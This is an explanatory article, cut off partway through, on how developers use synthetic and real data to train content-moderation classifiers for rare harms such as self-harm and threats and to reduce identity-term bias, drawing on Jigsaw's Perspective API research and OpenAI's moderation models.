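# Synthetic training data for content moderation: rare harms and identity bias

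## Why some harms are rare in training data and why classifiers flag identity words

Content moderation means finding and acting on posts, comments and messages that break a platform's rules. Large platforms receive far more text than people can read, so they use classifiers, programs that score a text for each kind of prohibited content, such as hate speech, threats or encouragement of self-harm. Developers train classifiers on labelled examples, but some harms are so rare that a random sample of traffic contains almost none of them. Harmless texts that name certain groups, such as gay people or Muslims, can also be scarce compared with abusive texts that use the same words, so a classifier ends up flagging the words themselves.

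Developers try to address both problems with synthetic data, which consists of training examples written by a program or a language model rather than collected from users. Data that helps with one problem may not help with the other.

### How developers train and measure a classifier

A developer starts from a written policy that divides prohibited content into categories. Annotators read each text in a sample and mark any prohibited categories it falls into. These human-labeled examples are called gold data. During training, the classifier gives each text a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the training program compares it with the label *y*, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The usual penalty for a mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty. Afterwards, the developer picks a threshold,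 and the system flags every text that scores above it.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a self-harm rate of 0.04% in a sample of user prompts at OpenAI. At that rate, 100,000 texts contain 40 harmful ones, and a developer who wants 1,000 examples and samples at random has to pay annotators to read about 2.5 million texts. Rarity also makes training harder. A model that outputs 0.0004 for every text already has an average loss of about 0.0035, compared with 0.69 for a model that always outputs 0.5, so learning to recognize the harmful texts can reduce the loss very little further.

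Most platforms keep their moderation records private, but the social network Bluesky publishes its labels as a data stream. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected this stream for the whole of 2025. Of the 10.7 million labels on posts that they could retrieve, 7.4 million were for pornography. Threats accounted for 11,640 and self-harm for 10,187, or about one label in a thousand each. These are counts of Bluesky's labels, so they don't directly measure what its users posted.

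A classifier can be right or wrong in two ways each. It can flag a harmful text (a true positive, TP) or a harmless one (a false positive, FP), and it can pass a harmless text (a true negative, TN) or a harmful one (a false negative, FN). The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful texts caught.
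- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either one is low.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of self-harm texts and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. On 100,000 texts at a prevalence of 0.04% it produces this:

| | Harmful texts (40) | Harmless texts (99,960) |
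|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | about 1,000 |
| Passed | 4 | about 98,960 |

Precision is 36 out of roughly 1,036, or about 3.5%, and F1 is about 0.07. A moderator reviewing the flags reads about 28 harmless texts for every harmful one. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 99%, which is lower than the 99.96% scored by a program that never flags anything.

The general formula appears in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026). With prevalence *p*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*,

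precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

As *p* shrinks, precision goes to zero unless *F* shrinks with it. The classifier in the example would need a false positive rate of about 0.036%, roughly 28 times lower, for half its flags to be right. The formula also shows why test results can make a system look better than it is. On a test set in which 10% of the texts are harmful, the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, has a precision of 91%.

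General-purpose language models also had high recall but poor precision at detecting harmful content in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025). When they judged sentences one at a time, they often caught more than 85 to 95% of the harmful ones, but their precision was often below 30%. Harmful sentences made up 10 to 40% of those datasets, a far higher share than on a real platform, which makes high precision easier to achieve.

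Developers can raise a classifier's threshold to increase precision, but this lowers recall, and Bluesky has accepted that tradeoff. Singh and colleagues checked 1,000 labelled posts, in roughly equal numbers per harm category, and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They then read 1,000 random posts, judged 27 to be unsafe, and found that Bluesky had labelled 6 of them, a recall of 0.222. That estimate rests on a small sample, but other results in the audit point to high thresholds as the cause. In the open-source version of Bluesky's rules, the self-harm label applies only when an image classifier's score reaches 0.96. In a separate test, 22 of the 36 unsafe image posts that Bluesky had not labelled scored between 0.55 and the relevant threshold.

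Because precision and recall depend on the threshold, researchers often report a summary over all thresholds. They plot precision against recall as the threshold falls and measure the area under the curve, known as the AUPRC or average precision. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that ranks texts at random scores about the prevalence, which is 0.0004 in the self-harm example. Scores tend to be low on real traffic. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022. Hate speech made up 0.7% of them on average. Across the models tested, average precision was 40% on academic hate speech datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

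Many researchers prefer AUPRC to the older AUROC, often called simply AUC, because they consider it better suited to rare categories. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that AUPRC is not better in general. AUPRC gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring texts, which may suit a team with few reviewers but can be unfair to some groups. If harm is sufficiently rarer in texts about one group than in texts about another, correcting a mistake in the group with more harm will raise AUPRC most. A developer who tunes only for AUPRC can therefore improve the rare-harm figures while neglecting groups with less harm. F1 can also give too little weight to rare categories when a system covers several. A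 common solution is macro-F1, which *Case as Judge* (2026) defines as the plain average of each category's F1, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one.

### How a model learns an identity word as a signal

The best-documented case of identity bias is the Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, opened in 2017. Websites sent comments to Perspective, which scored them for toxicity. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times and other publishers built it into their comment systems (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, *Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026).

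Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) that toxicity models trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". This is an example of unintended identity bias, where a classifier's scores or error rates differ by the group a text mentions even though the rules give no reason for it.

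Training data account for much of classifiers' tendency to flag identity words. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) counted 868 comments containing "gay" in the dataset that Dixon's team released. Annotators had labelled 57.4% of them toxic, compared with 9.6% of all 159,686 comments. The toxic share was 34.4% for "homosexual", 21.6% for "Mexican" and 13.1% for "black". Dixon and colleagues reported that "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of comments overall. This is consistent with the 57.4% figure, since by Bayes' rule 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 is about 0.58.

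Training favors any feature that lowers a model's average loss, and the word "gay" is very useful for this because it raises the chance of a toxic label from 9.6% to 57.4%. The model could in principle learn to use the rest of the sentence, but only about 370 of the dataset's nearly 160,000 comments contain "gay" and are harmless, so misclassifying them adds too little to the loss to correct the model's reliance on the word. Comment length adds to the bias, because toxic comments tend to be short and a short comment has few other words to weigh against the identity term.

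Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, measured how much individual words contributed to a classifier's toxicity scores. Their baseline, a small neural network trained on Wikipedia comments, gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085. They used integrated gradients, a technique that moves in small steps from a blank input to the real sentence and adds up how much each word shifts the output along the way. Over the test set, "gay" contributed 0.272 on average, while the average word in the vocabulary contributed about zero. The network stores each word as a list of numbers, and the words with lists closest to that of "gay" were mostly obscenities and insults.

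When Liu and Avci replaced every identity term with one neutral marker, F1 on ordinary comments fell from 0.728 to 0.607. Penalizing any contribution from identity terms during training worked better. F1 rose to 0.752, and the toxicity score for "I am gay" dropped to 0.141. New data is therefore not the only remedy, and any case for synthetic examples has to include a comparison with changes to the training procedure that need no extra text.

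The way researchers collect data can add to the imbalance. Because hate speech is rare, they often search for it by keyword. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) names this practice as one cause of false positives on sentences like "As a Muslim woman, I agree". Identity bias is also a scarcity problem, because the training data has too few harmless examples that name the group.

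### Balancing the data with real text

For each identity term that appeared disproportionately in toxic comments, Dixon and colleagues added non-toxic text containing the term until its toxic share matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for each band of comment length. In total, they added 4,620 passages to 127,820 labelled comments.

Those passages came from published Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed to be non-toxic. Annotators checked 1,000 and confirmed that 99.5% were. Only the test data was synthetic, so the results are evidence that balancing a dataset can reduce identity bias, but not evidence for or against machine-written training data.

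For the test, the team wrote sentence templates with a slot for an identity term, some harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ___"). Filling the slots with about 50 terms gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same templates, so if the classifier makes more mistakes on one term than on another, the term must be the cause.

The team trained three versions of the model, ten times each: a baseline, a version with the balancing passages, and a control with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. The control separates the effect of balance from the effect of more text. The team measured bias by adding up the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. This false positive equality difference fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the balancing passages, a drop of 29%, but rose slightly to 77.72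 with random passages. The balancing passages also lowered the corresponding sum for false negatives from 36.73 to 30.73, and AUC on ordinary comments barely moved (0.960 before, 0.959 after).

A 29% drop leaves most of the gap in place. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a useless classifier that gives every text the same answer has an equality difference of zero. The measure therefore needs an accuracy figure beside it.

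### Subgroup measures, and what they showed about Perspective

The equality difference also depends on the threshold, but many sites used Perspective's scores to sort comments without any threshold. Dixon's team had also proposed a threshold-free measure, pinned AUC. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), the same researchers withdrew their support for it because it gives distorted results when the share of toxic examples differs between groups, which is nearly always the case in real data.

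Their replacement came in Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Choose an identity group. Call the texts that mention it the subgroup and all other texts the background, and split each into toxic (positive) and non-toxic (negative). Three AUCs follow, each from a different pairing:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and non-toxic texts within the subgroup. A low value means that the model cannot tell abuse from harmless talk when the group comes up.
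- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background texts with non-toxic subgroup texts. A low value means that harmless mentions of the group outscore real abuse elsewhere, which leads to false positives.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic background texts with toxic subgroup texts. A low value means that abuse of the group scores below harmless text elsewhere, which leads to false negatives.

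Borkan and colleagues applied these metrics to the first version of Perspective's toxicity model, TOXICITY@1, and to the then-current version, TOXICITY@6, whose training data included additions like those Dixon's team had devised. The BPSN AUC on the template sentences changed as follows.

| Identity term | TOXICITY@1 | TOXICITY@6 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
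| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |

A value of 0.43 is worse than chance: the first model scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence about somebody else more often than not. Yet the Subgroup AUC for the same word was 0.98, so within sentences about homosexual people, the model ranked abuse above harmless talk almost perfectly. The identity word had raised the scores of all these sentences, so no single threshold works for every group.

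On this test, the repair lowered the scores of harmless sentences containing "gay" enough that they mostly fell below those of real abuse, but they still usually scored higher than other harmless sentences. The paper also reports the average equality gap, which compares harmless subgroup texts with harmless background texts and has a maximum of 0.5. For "gay" it fell only from 0.48 to 0.47, which means a harmless template sentence containing the word still outscored a harmless sentence from the rest of the set about 97% of the time.

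Template sentences are short and simple, so the team also had crowd workers label 1.8 million real comments for toxicity and mark the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. Tests on the real comments revealed more bias than tests on the templates. The newer model beat the older one on comments under 100 characters, where most of the training text had been added, but the two performed similarly when comments of all lengths were combined. Results did not improve for Black and Asian identities, for which Jigsaw had added no extra non-toxic text. Developers should probably expect synthetic data, too, to help mainly with the kinds of comments and identities it covers.

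*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a second template test that recurs in later research. It is a public suite of 3,728 short sentences in 29 functional tests, which probe hate speech classifiers by type of expression and by target across seven groups. It pairs hateful sentences with near-identical harmless ones, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". Perspective correctly classified 84.1% of neutral statements about the groups but only 54.0% of positive ones, wrongly flagging the rest as hateful. HateCheck exposes such faults well, but its scores are a poor guide to performance in deployment. Tonneau and colleagues found that the models with an average precision of 9.4% on random tweets reached 87.2% on HateCheck.

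Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers users no help with moving to another service. Researchers had already struggled to compare its results over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without fixed version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe one case in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts in a standard dataset as toxic. They have archived scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, but after the shutdown nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to score new text with Perspective or rerun an old experiment.

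### Ways of making synthetic examples

Wikipedia contains plenty of harmless text about gay people, but few credible threats or posts that encourage self-harm, and developers have no comparable public source of those. This shortage is a practical reason to create synthetic examples, which developers do in several ways.

| Method | What the developer does | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
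| Template | Writes a sentence with a slot and fills the slot from a list of words | The person who wrote the template |
| Zero-shot prompting | Describes the wanted text to a language model and gives no examples | The prompt, an annotator or a judge model |
| Few-shot prompting | Gives the language model a few existing examples to imitate | The examples, an annotator or a judge model |
| Paraphrase | Has a program or language model reword an existing example | The original example |
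| Label-flipping edit | Changes a few words so that the correct label reverses | The opposite of the original label |
| Identity swap | Replaces one identity term with another | The original example |

The generator is the language model that writes the text. A judge model assigns labels in place of a human annotator. Enlarging a training set with altered or newly generated examples is usually called data augmentation. Paraphrases, label-flipping edits and identity swaps all start from text that the developer already has.

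The methods suit different shortages. Prompting can produce threats or self-harm posts where a developer has almost none. Paraphrase can only reword existing posts, so a hundred rewordings of 40 posts still describe the same 40 situations. Label-flipping edits help a model learn the boundary between categories. A model trained on "I hate immigrants" with one label and "I love immigrants" with the other can't use the word "immigrants" to tell them apart.

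Identity swaps target bias by changing which group a text refers to. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, ask how a prediction would change after such a swap, and note that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. Researchers can use swapped sentences to measure this bias, for instance by how much scores vary across versions (counterfactual variance), or add them to the training set to reduce it. The method assumes that the rest of the sentence makes equal sense for every group and deserves the same label. Zhang and colleagues give "He gives birth" as an example where this assumption fails, and they doubt that swapping is practical when there are many groups.

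The main weakness of prompted text is unreliable labels. A template's author knows what each sentence means, but a model prompted for a harmless remark about Muslims may return a hostile one, or a bland one that no user would post. If the developer takes the label from the prompt, the hostile remark enters the training set labeled as harmless. Paying people to check the labels costs far less than paying them to read 2.5 million posts to find 1,000 examples. A judge model is cheaper still, but it may have learned the same association between identity words and abuse that the new data was supposed to remove.

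## How OpenAI's moderation model used synthetic examples

In August 2022 OpenAI launched the Moderation endpoint, a free service that scores text submitted by developers for each kind of harmful content (OpenAI, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). Markov and colleagues, who built the classifier, explained their methods, which included four uses of synthetic data. One clearly improved performance on hate speech, and another made the classifier worse.

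The team started with very few examples of some harms. Self-harm content made up 0.04% of sampled user prompts, and hateful content involving threats made up 0.017%. The classifier had to score eight categories separately: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus three severe subcategories (sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence). OpenAI's policy allowed neutral statements about a group's identity and hate speech quoted for commentary, so a classifier that flagged every use of "gay" or "Muslim" would have been wrong under the company's own rules.

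### Generated text where real examples were missing

OpenAI's team had trouble finding public datasets on self-harm and graphic violence. Without examples, it could not build a first version of the classifier or train annotators, so it wrote templates for zero-shot prompts to GPT-3, a large OpenAI language model of the time. The prompt printed in the paper is for an online forum post about cutting, narrated by a friend who is a teenage girl. The post had to describe an act from the previous week, be of average writing quality with some errors, include the word "camera", and avoid the phrase "self-harm". A program filled in some of these details at random to vary the posts. The ban on "self-harm" presumably kept the classifier from relying almost entirely on that phrase.

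The team labelled the generated posts and used them as its initial dataset. The paper doesn't report the classifier's scores with and without these posts, so their contribution is unknown. The posts only had to make the first model good enough to start finding real examples, which is much easier than performing well on real traffic.

Some subcategories still had hardly any harmful examples after several rounds of collecting real ones. For these, the team generated synthetic examples using few-shot prompts built from existing harmful texts, and sent them to annotators for labelling. Staff also inspected the synthetic examples by hand, because a generator can reproduce and amplify the biases in its prompts. Markov and colleagues report a "nontrivial performance improvement" from this data but give no figure and don't name the subcategories.

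### Templates against identity bias

Earlier versions of the classifier gave "black women." a high score for hate. OpenAI staff also red-teamed new models before release, testing them by hand for weaknesses, and found that sentences with possible racial terms such as "black" got high scores for hate and violence. The classifier should label "I hate black people!" as hate, but not "I hate black cats!"

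To counter this, the team wrote templates that tended to draw hateful predictions, such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence was hateful when the subject was a demographic group and safe when it was an object, such as "black blanket". The team added 69,000 curated synthetic examples to about 90,000 labelled public ones, and AUPRC on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. Both figures are averages over three training runs, measured on real text from OpenAI's traffic.

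Markov and colleagues attribute the gain to the contrast between subjects. In their view it taught the model that neither a negative word nor a group name is enough to make a sentence hateful, and that only the two together might be. The template they describe supports only half of that explanation. Sorting sentences by subject and by tone gives four kinds, and the template produces two of them:

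| | Insulting | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| **Group** | "Latinos are selfish" (hateful; in the set) | "Latinos live here" (harmless; missing) |
| **Object** | "Black blankets are selfish" (harmless; in the set) | "Black blankets are warm" (harmless; missing) |

A model can learn from the left-hand column that an insult alone is not hate speech. But every template sentence that names a group is hateful, so the model can't learn from the column that a group name alone is harmless.

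Suppose a simple classifier gives each text a score *s* = σ(*ag* + *bn* + *c*), where *g* is 1 if the text names a group and 0 otherwise, *n* is 1 if it contains an insult and 0 otherwise, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Under cross-entropy loss, each text that names a group changes *a* by an amount proportional to *y* − *s*, where *y* is the text's label. The template sentences are all labeled 1, so *y* − *s* is always positive and each sentence increases *a*. Every template sentence also contains an insult, so the classifier can't learn from them whether the insult matters. A classifier that flagged every group name and ignored the rest of the sentence would label them all correctly.

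Only harmless texts (*y* = 0) that name a group can lower *a* again. These had to come from the public datasets or labelled traffic, where they may be scarce. If those sources contain 1,000 texts that name a group, 100 of them hateful, adding 1,000 hateful template sentences about the group raises the hateful share from 10% to 55%. Dixon's team at Jigsaw instead added only harmless text containing the overrepresented terms. OpenAI's model was far more flexible than this two-feature classifier and could learn that a group name and an insult indicate hate only in combination, provided the other data contained enough neutral mentions of the group.

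The objects in the templates probably help most with words that have a second meaning. The model can learn from "black blanket" that "black" can be a color, which is directly relevant to the sentence about cats. Few objects would help in the same way with "gay" or "Muslim". The team's own example of the fault, "Black women.", is a neutral mention of a group, which the printed template pattern doesn't cover. The team published only that one pattern and elsewhere calls the set "balanced" without saying in what respect, so it may have written neutral templates as well.

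The classifier sometimes scored the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hateful. Markov and colleagues found 21 training examples containing the phrase, 17 of them labeled harmful. All 21 came from HateCheck, a suite of sentences designed to expose identity bias. They suggest this imbalance as a possible cause. If they are right, training on HateCheck contributed to identity bias in the classifier.

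The team found the phrase with a method called input reduction, which removes pieces of a text one at a time as long as the model's score stays above 0.8. On average, this cut training examples from 722 characters to 16. The team estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. Manual review of the other 3% found irrelevant symbols, such as full stops, and long fragments that suggested the model had memorized training examples.

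### Results for each category

The 0.134 gain on hate speech comes from an experiment that covered all eight categories. The team trained one version of the model on the public data, a second on that data plus the 69,000 synthetic examples, and a third on both plus 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic. The average AUPRC of each was as follows.

| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus synthetic and real traffic |
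|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The synthetic examples did little to improve the score for self-harm, and the score for graphic violence fell by almost half. The team had struggled to find public data for both categories. The score for hateful threats, the rarest harm in the sampled prompts, improved by 0.177.

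The largest gain was in sexual content involving minors, which is hard to explain with templates about selfish people and blankets. The 69,000 examples may have included other material, since Markov and colleagues mention that they also used text from language models to fix weaknesses. Training on one category may also have helped others, because all eight shared most of the network. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement on hate speech came from the contrast between groups and objects, because it didn't include a comparison with 69,000 synthetic examples that lacked the contrast.

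Small differences in the table may also be noise. The validation set appears to be the same set of about 5,500 texts that the team used elsewhere in the paper. A random sample of that size would contain only about five self-harm texts, but the team doesn't explain in the paper how it chose the set.

The gain on hate speech also disappeared under a different training method. OpenAI's traffic differed from the public datasets: its texts were usually much longer, and often contained few-shot prompts. To reduce the effect of this difference, the team tried domain adversarial training, which adds a second network, the critic, that learns to tell public texts from production texts by looking at the classifier's internal representation of them. The gap between the critic's average scores for the two sources is

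*L*_d = | mean critic score on public texts − mean critic score on production texts |.

Training adjusts the critic's weights to widen this gap, and the classifier's weights to narrow it and minimize the ordinary classification loss. The classifier therefore comes to rely on features that the two sources share. The team used 100,000 production texts, which did not need labels.

With domain adversarial training, adding the synthetic examples lowered AUPRC from 0.491 to 0.476 on hate and from 0.643 to 0.577 on hateful threats. On self-harm, unlabelled traffic helped much more than synthetic text. Domain adversarial training on public data alone raised the score from 0.063 to 0.281, and adding the synthetic examples raised it to 0.296. On graphic violence, the score rose from 0.165 to 0.453 with domain adversarial training, and then to 0.507 with the synthetic examples. The best score on hate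 without labelled traffic was still 0.551, from ordinary training with synthetic data, so whether the synthetic examples help depends on both the category and the training method.

### No before-and-after measure of bias

Markov and colleagues write that the curated set reduced identity bias "to some degree", but they don't report measurements of that bias before and after they added it, either in the paper or in its appendix. They give no false positive rates by group and no scores for sentences that differ only in the group they name. In the limitations section, they acknowledge that the templates did not eliminate the problem, and that "gay" might still raise a text's hate score and "her" its sexual score.

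The rise in AUPRC on hateful content doesn't measure identity bias, because a model can raise its AUPRC by catching more real abuse while scoring harmless sentences about gay people the same as before. HateCheck is the obvious public test, but it was no longer an independent test of this classifier because the team had used HateCheck sentences in training.

### Bulk text that no one checked

The team also tested whether quantity could make up for unreliable labels. It generated twice as many zero-shot and few-shot examples as its labelled training set contained, and added them to that set. This time it took the labels from the prompts. If a zero-shot prompt asked for harmful text, the team labelled the output harmful, and if all the examples in a few-shot prompt were safe, it labelled the output safe.

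Adding this synthetic text made the classifier worse, though Markov and colleagues don't report by how much or in which categories. They note that earlier studies had found such data helpful, but many of those studies started with only a handful of labelled examples. OpenAI already had a large, carefully labelled set, and they suspect that noise in the synthetic text made training less efficient.

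That explanation is plausible. If one generated text in ten didn't match its prompt, a developer who added 200,000 synthetic texts to 100,000 labelled ones would add 20,000 wrong labels. The errors would matter much less to a developer with only 50 labelled texts, because labels that are right nine times in ten would still add a lot of information.

The team took much more care over its human labels. For each category, auditors checked ten texts that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the model had scored above 50%, since a random audit would have consisted almost entirely of easy, harmless texts. The team also periodically split its training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. It flagged every text where the model disagreed with the label and audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of those were mislabelled, annotators labelled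 all the flagged texts again.

Few-shot text helped when annotators labelled it and staff inspected it, but it was also part of the bulk set that did harm. Human checking is the most obvious difference, though the bulk set was also much larger, included zero-shot text and was not confined to subcategories that were short of examples. The experiment doesn't separate these factors. Having annotators relabel a portion of the bulk text would have shown whether the harm came from the labels or from the text itself, which may have been too unlike real traffic to be useful in such quantities.

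### Finding rare examples in real traffic

As an alternative to writing rare examples, OpenAI searched for them with active learning, in which the current model helps choose the texts that people label next. The team drew a large random sample of its traffic, masked personal information and had the latest classifier score every text. It then picked some texts for annotators at random, to keep part of the data representative. It picked others from texts that scored above a threshold in some category and so were probably harmful, and the rest from texts that scored close to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

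To test the method, the team started with a model trained on 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the model scored 500,000 production texts, annotators labelled about 2,000 of them, and the team trained a new model on the enlarged set. For comparison, the team repeated the procedure with random selection. Active learning found 10 to 22 times as many harmful texts as random selection, depending on the category. The greatest improvement was for hateful threats, which made up 0.67% of the texts selected by active learning and 0.03% of those selected at random.

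Self-harm texts made up 1.85% of those selected for annotators, compared with 0.09% under random selection. That comes to about 111 of the 6,000 texts annotators read over three rounds, instead of about 5. At those rates, finding 1,000 self-harm examples would require annotators to read about 54,000 texts instead of 1.1 million. Markov and colleagues report that this improved the classifier up to tenfold for rare categories.

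The largest gains in the category results also came from real traffic. Adding 60,000 labelled production texts to the public and synthetic data raised AUPRC from 0.086 to 0.621 on self-harm and from 0.551 to 0.843 on hate. The comparison favors real text because the test set came from the same traffic. The team also never trained a version on public and production data without the synthetic examples, so the paper can't show whether those examples still helped once enough real ones were available.

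Active learning may also help with identity bias. A harmless sentence that the model wrongly flags because it contains "gay" will score above the threshold or close to 0.5, so annotators will see it and mark it harmless. This supplies the neutral mentions that OpenAI's template lacked. About 60% of the texts in the active learning sample were safe, but the paper doesn't report how many of them mentioned an identity group, or whether the model handled such texts better afterwards.

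The method depends on having traffic to search and permission to use it. OpenAI obtained consent from the customers whose data it used. A company that has not launched its product has no traffic, and a classifier that was not trained on a type of harm may score examples of it so low that only the random portion of the sample would include them. Synthetic examples are most useful at this early stage, when they can train the first model to recognize self-harm well enough to begin the search.

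### OpenAI's later moderation models

OpenAI replaced the original classifier family in September 2024 with omni-moderation, a model based on GPT-4o that accepts images as well as text. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it scored 42% higher than its predecessor on an internal test covering 40 languages. This addressed a weakness of the original, whose training set was only about 5% non-English text. The announcement gives no results on identity bias. As of November 2026, OpenAI still presents omni-moderation in its developer guide as the model for general use, and advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policies rather than as automatic decisions to block.

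OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, published in June 2026, gives more detail. The training data for omni-moderation combined de-identified real-world data, active learning, expert annotation and "targeted synthetic data generation". The document doesn't say how much of the data was synthetic or which categories it was for. It gives AUPRC on text for each category, shown here beside the scores Markov and colleagues reported for the original model on a public test set.

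| Category | Original model | Omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Hateful threats | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |

Omni-moderation also scored 0.826 on statements of intent to self-harm, 0.673 on instructions for self-harm, 0.637 on threatening harassment, 0.747 on advice for illicit acts and 0.725 on violent illicit acts.

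The two columns are not strictly comparable. OpenAI links its figures to the dataset it released in 2022, but at least the labels must have changed since then, because they couldn't have originally covered illicit advice, a category the company added in 2024. The figures still suggest large gains on violence and harassment, but slight declines on hate and hateful threats. Omni-moderation's scores are all higher than those of the original classifier when trained on public and synthetic data alone, partly because the original classifier's scores came from a test on production traffic.

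The 2026 document repeats the original paper's account of fairness almost word for word, including the template about selfish people, the black blanket and the rise in AUPRC from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI attributes that rise to "an earlier version of the model" and says its models may still be biased toward certain demographic attributes. It gives no results by group for omni-moderation, so the published evidence on the templates is still the AUPRC figure from the original experiment.

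Another OpenAI approach may reduce the need for rare training examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that read a developer's written policy along with the text and reason about whether the text breaks it. The company recommends them to developers who have too few samples to train a good classifier for each risk. The models are slower and more expensive to run than classifiers, and OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. For self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out relevant content, which an internal reasoning model then reviews.

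Both gpt-oss-safeguard models reached an F1 of 82.9% on the 2022 moderation dataset, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). To test for bias, OpenAI used BBQ, a question-answering benchmark about social stereotypes. The larger model's accuracy on ambiguous questions was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the model it was based on. BBQ doesn't measure whether a moderation model flags harmless posts that name a group.

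On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) released a model card that includes results by demographic group for a newer classifier, which detects images of child sexual abuse. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports from the card that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. These errors are missed abuse, whereas the templates addressed false alarms. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organization, so real examples of a rare harm did not prevent a large gap between groups. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for making the gap visible and call on it to investigate the causes.

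## Expanding a thousand labelled posts with language models and with simple word edits

Bulk generated text made OpenAI's classifier worse, but OpenAI already had a large labelled set, and many developers start with much less. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2024) started with 1,000 labelled posts, added about 30,000 synthetic ones, and scored the resulting classifiers separately on posts about seven kinds of group. They compared language models with replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words, which takes much less computation. The word edits usually worked better.

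The language models tested had at most 1.3 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so their comparison with simple word edits is now mostly of historical interest. The method of generating and filtering the data is still relevant because later experiments with larger models followed the same steps.

### From 1,000 posts to 31,000

The posts came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of English posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Annotators had marked whether each post was hateful and whether it concerned race, religion, origin, gender, sexuality, age or disability, including when the post was harmless. After merging the annotators' answers, Casula and Tonelli had 35,243 posts, of which 9,046 were hateful. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 257 hateful posts, spread unevenly over the seven kinds of identity. Race and gender came up most often and age least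 often.

The researchers then acted as if they had only 1,000 gold posts and built a larger training set from them:

1. They showed the gold posts to a generator, either by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on all 1,000) or by putting three examples in each prompt.
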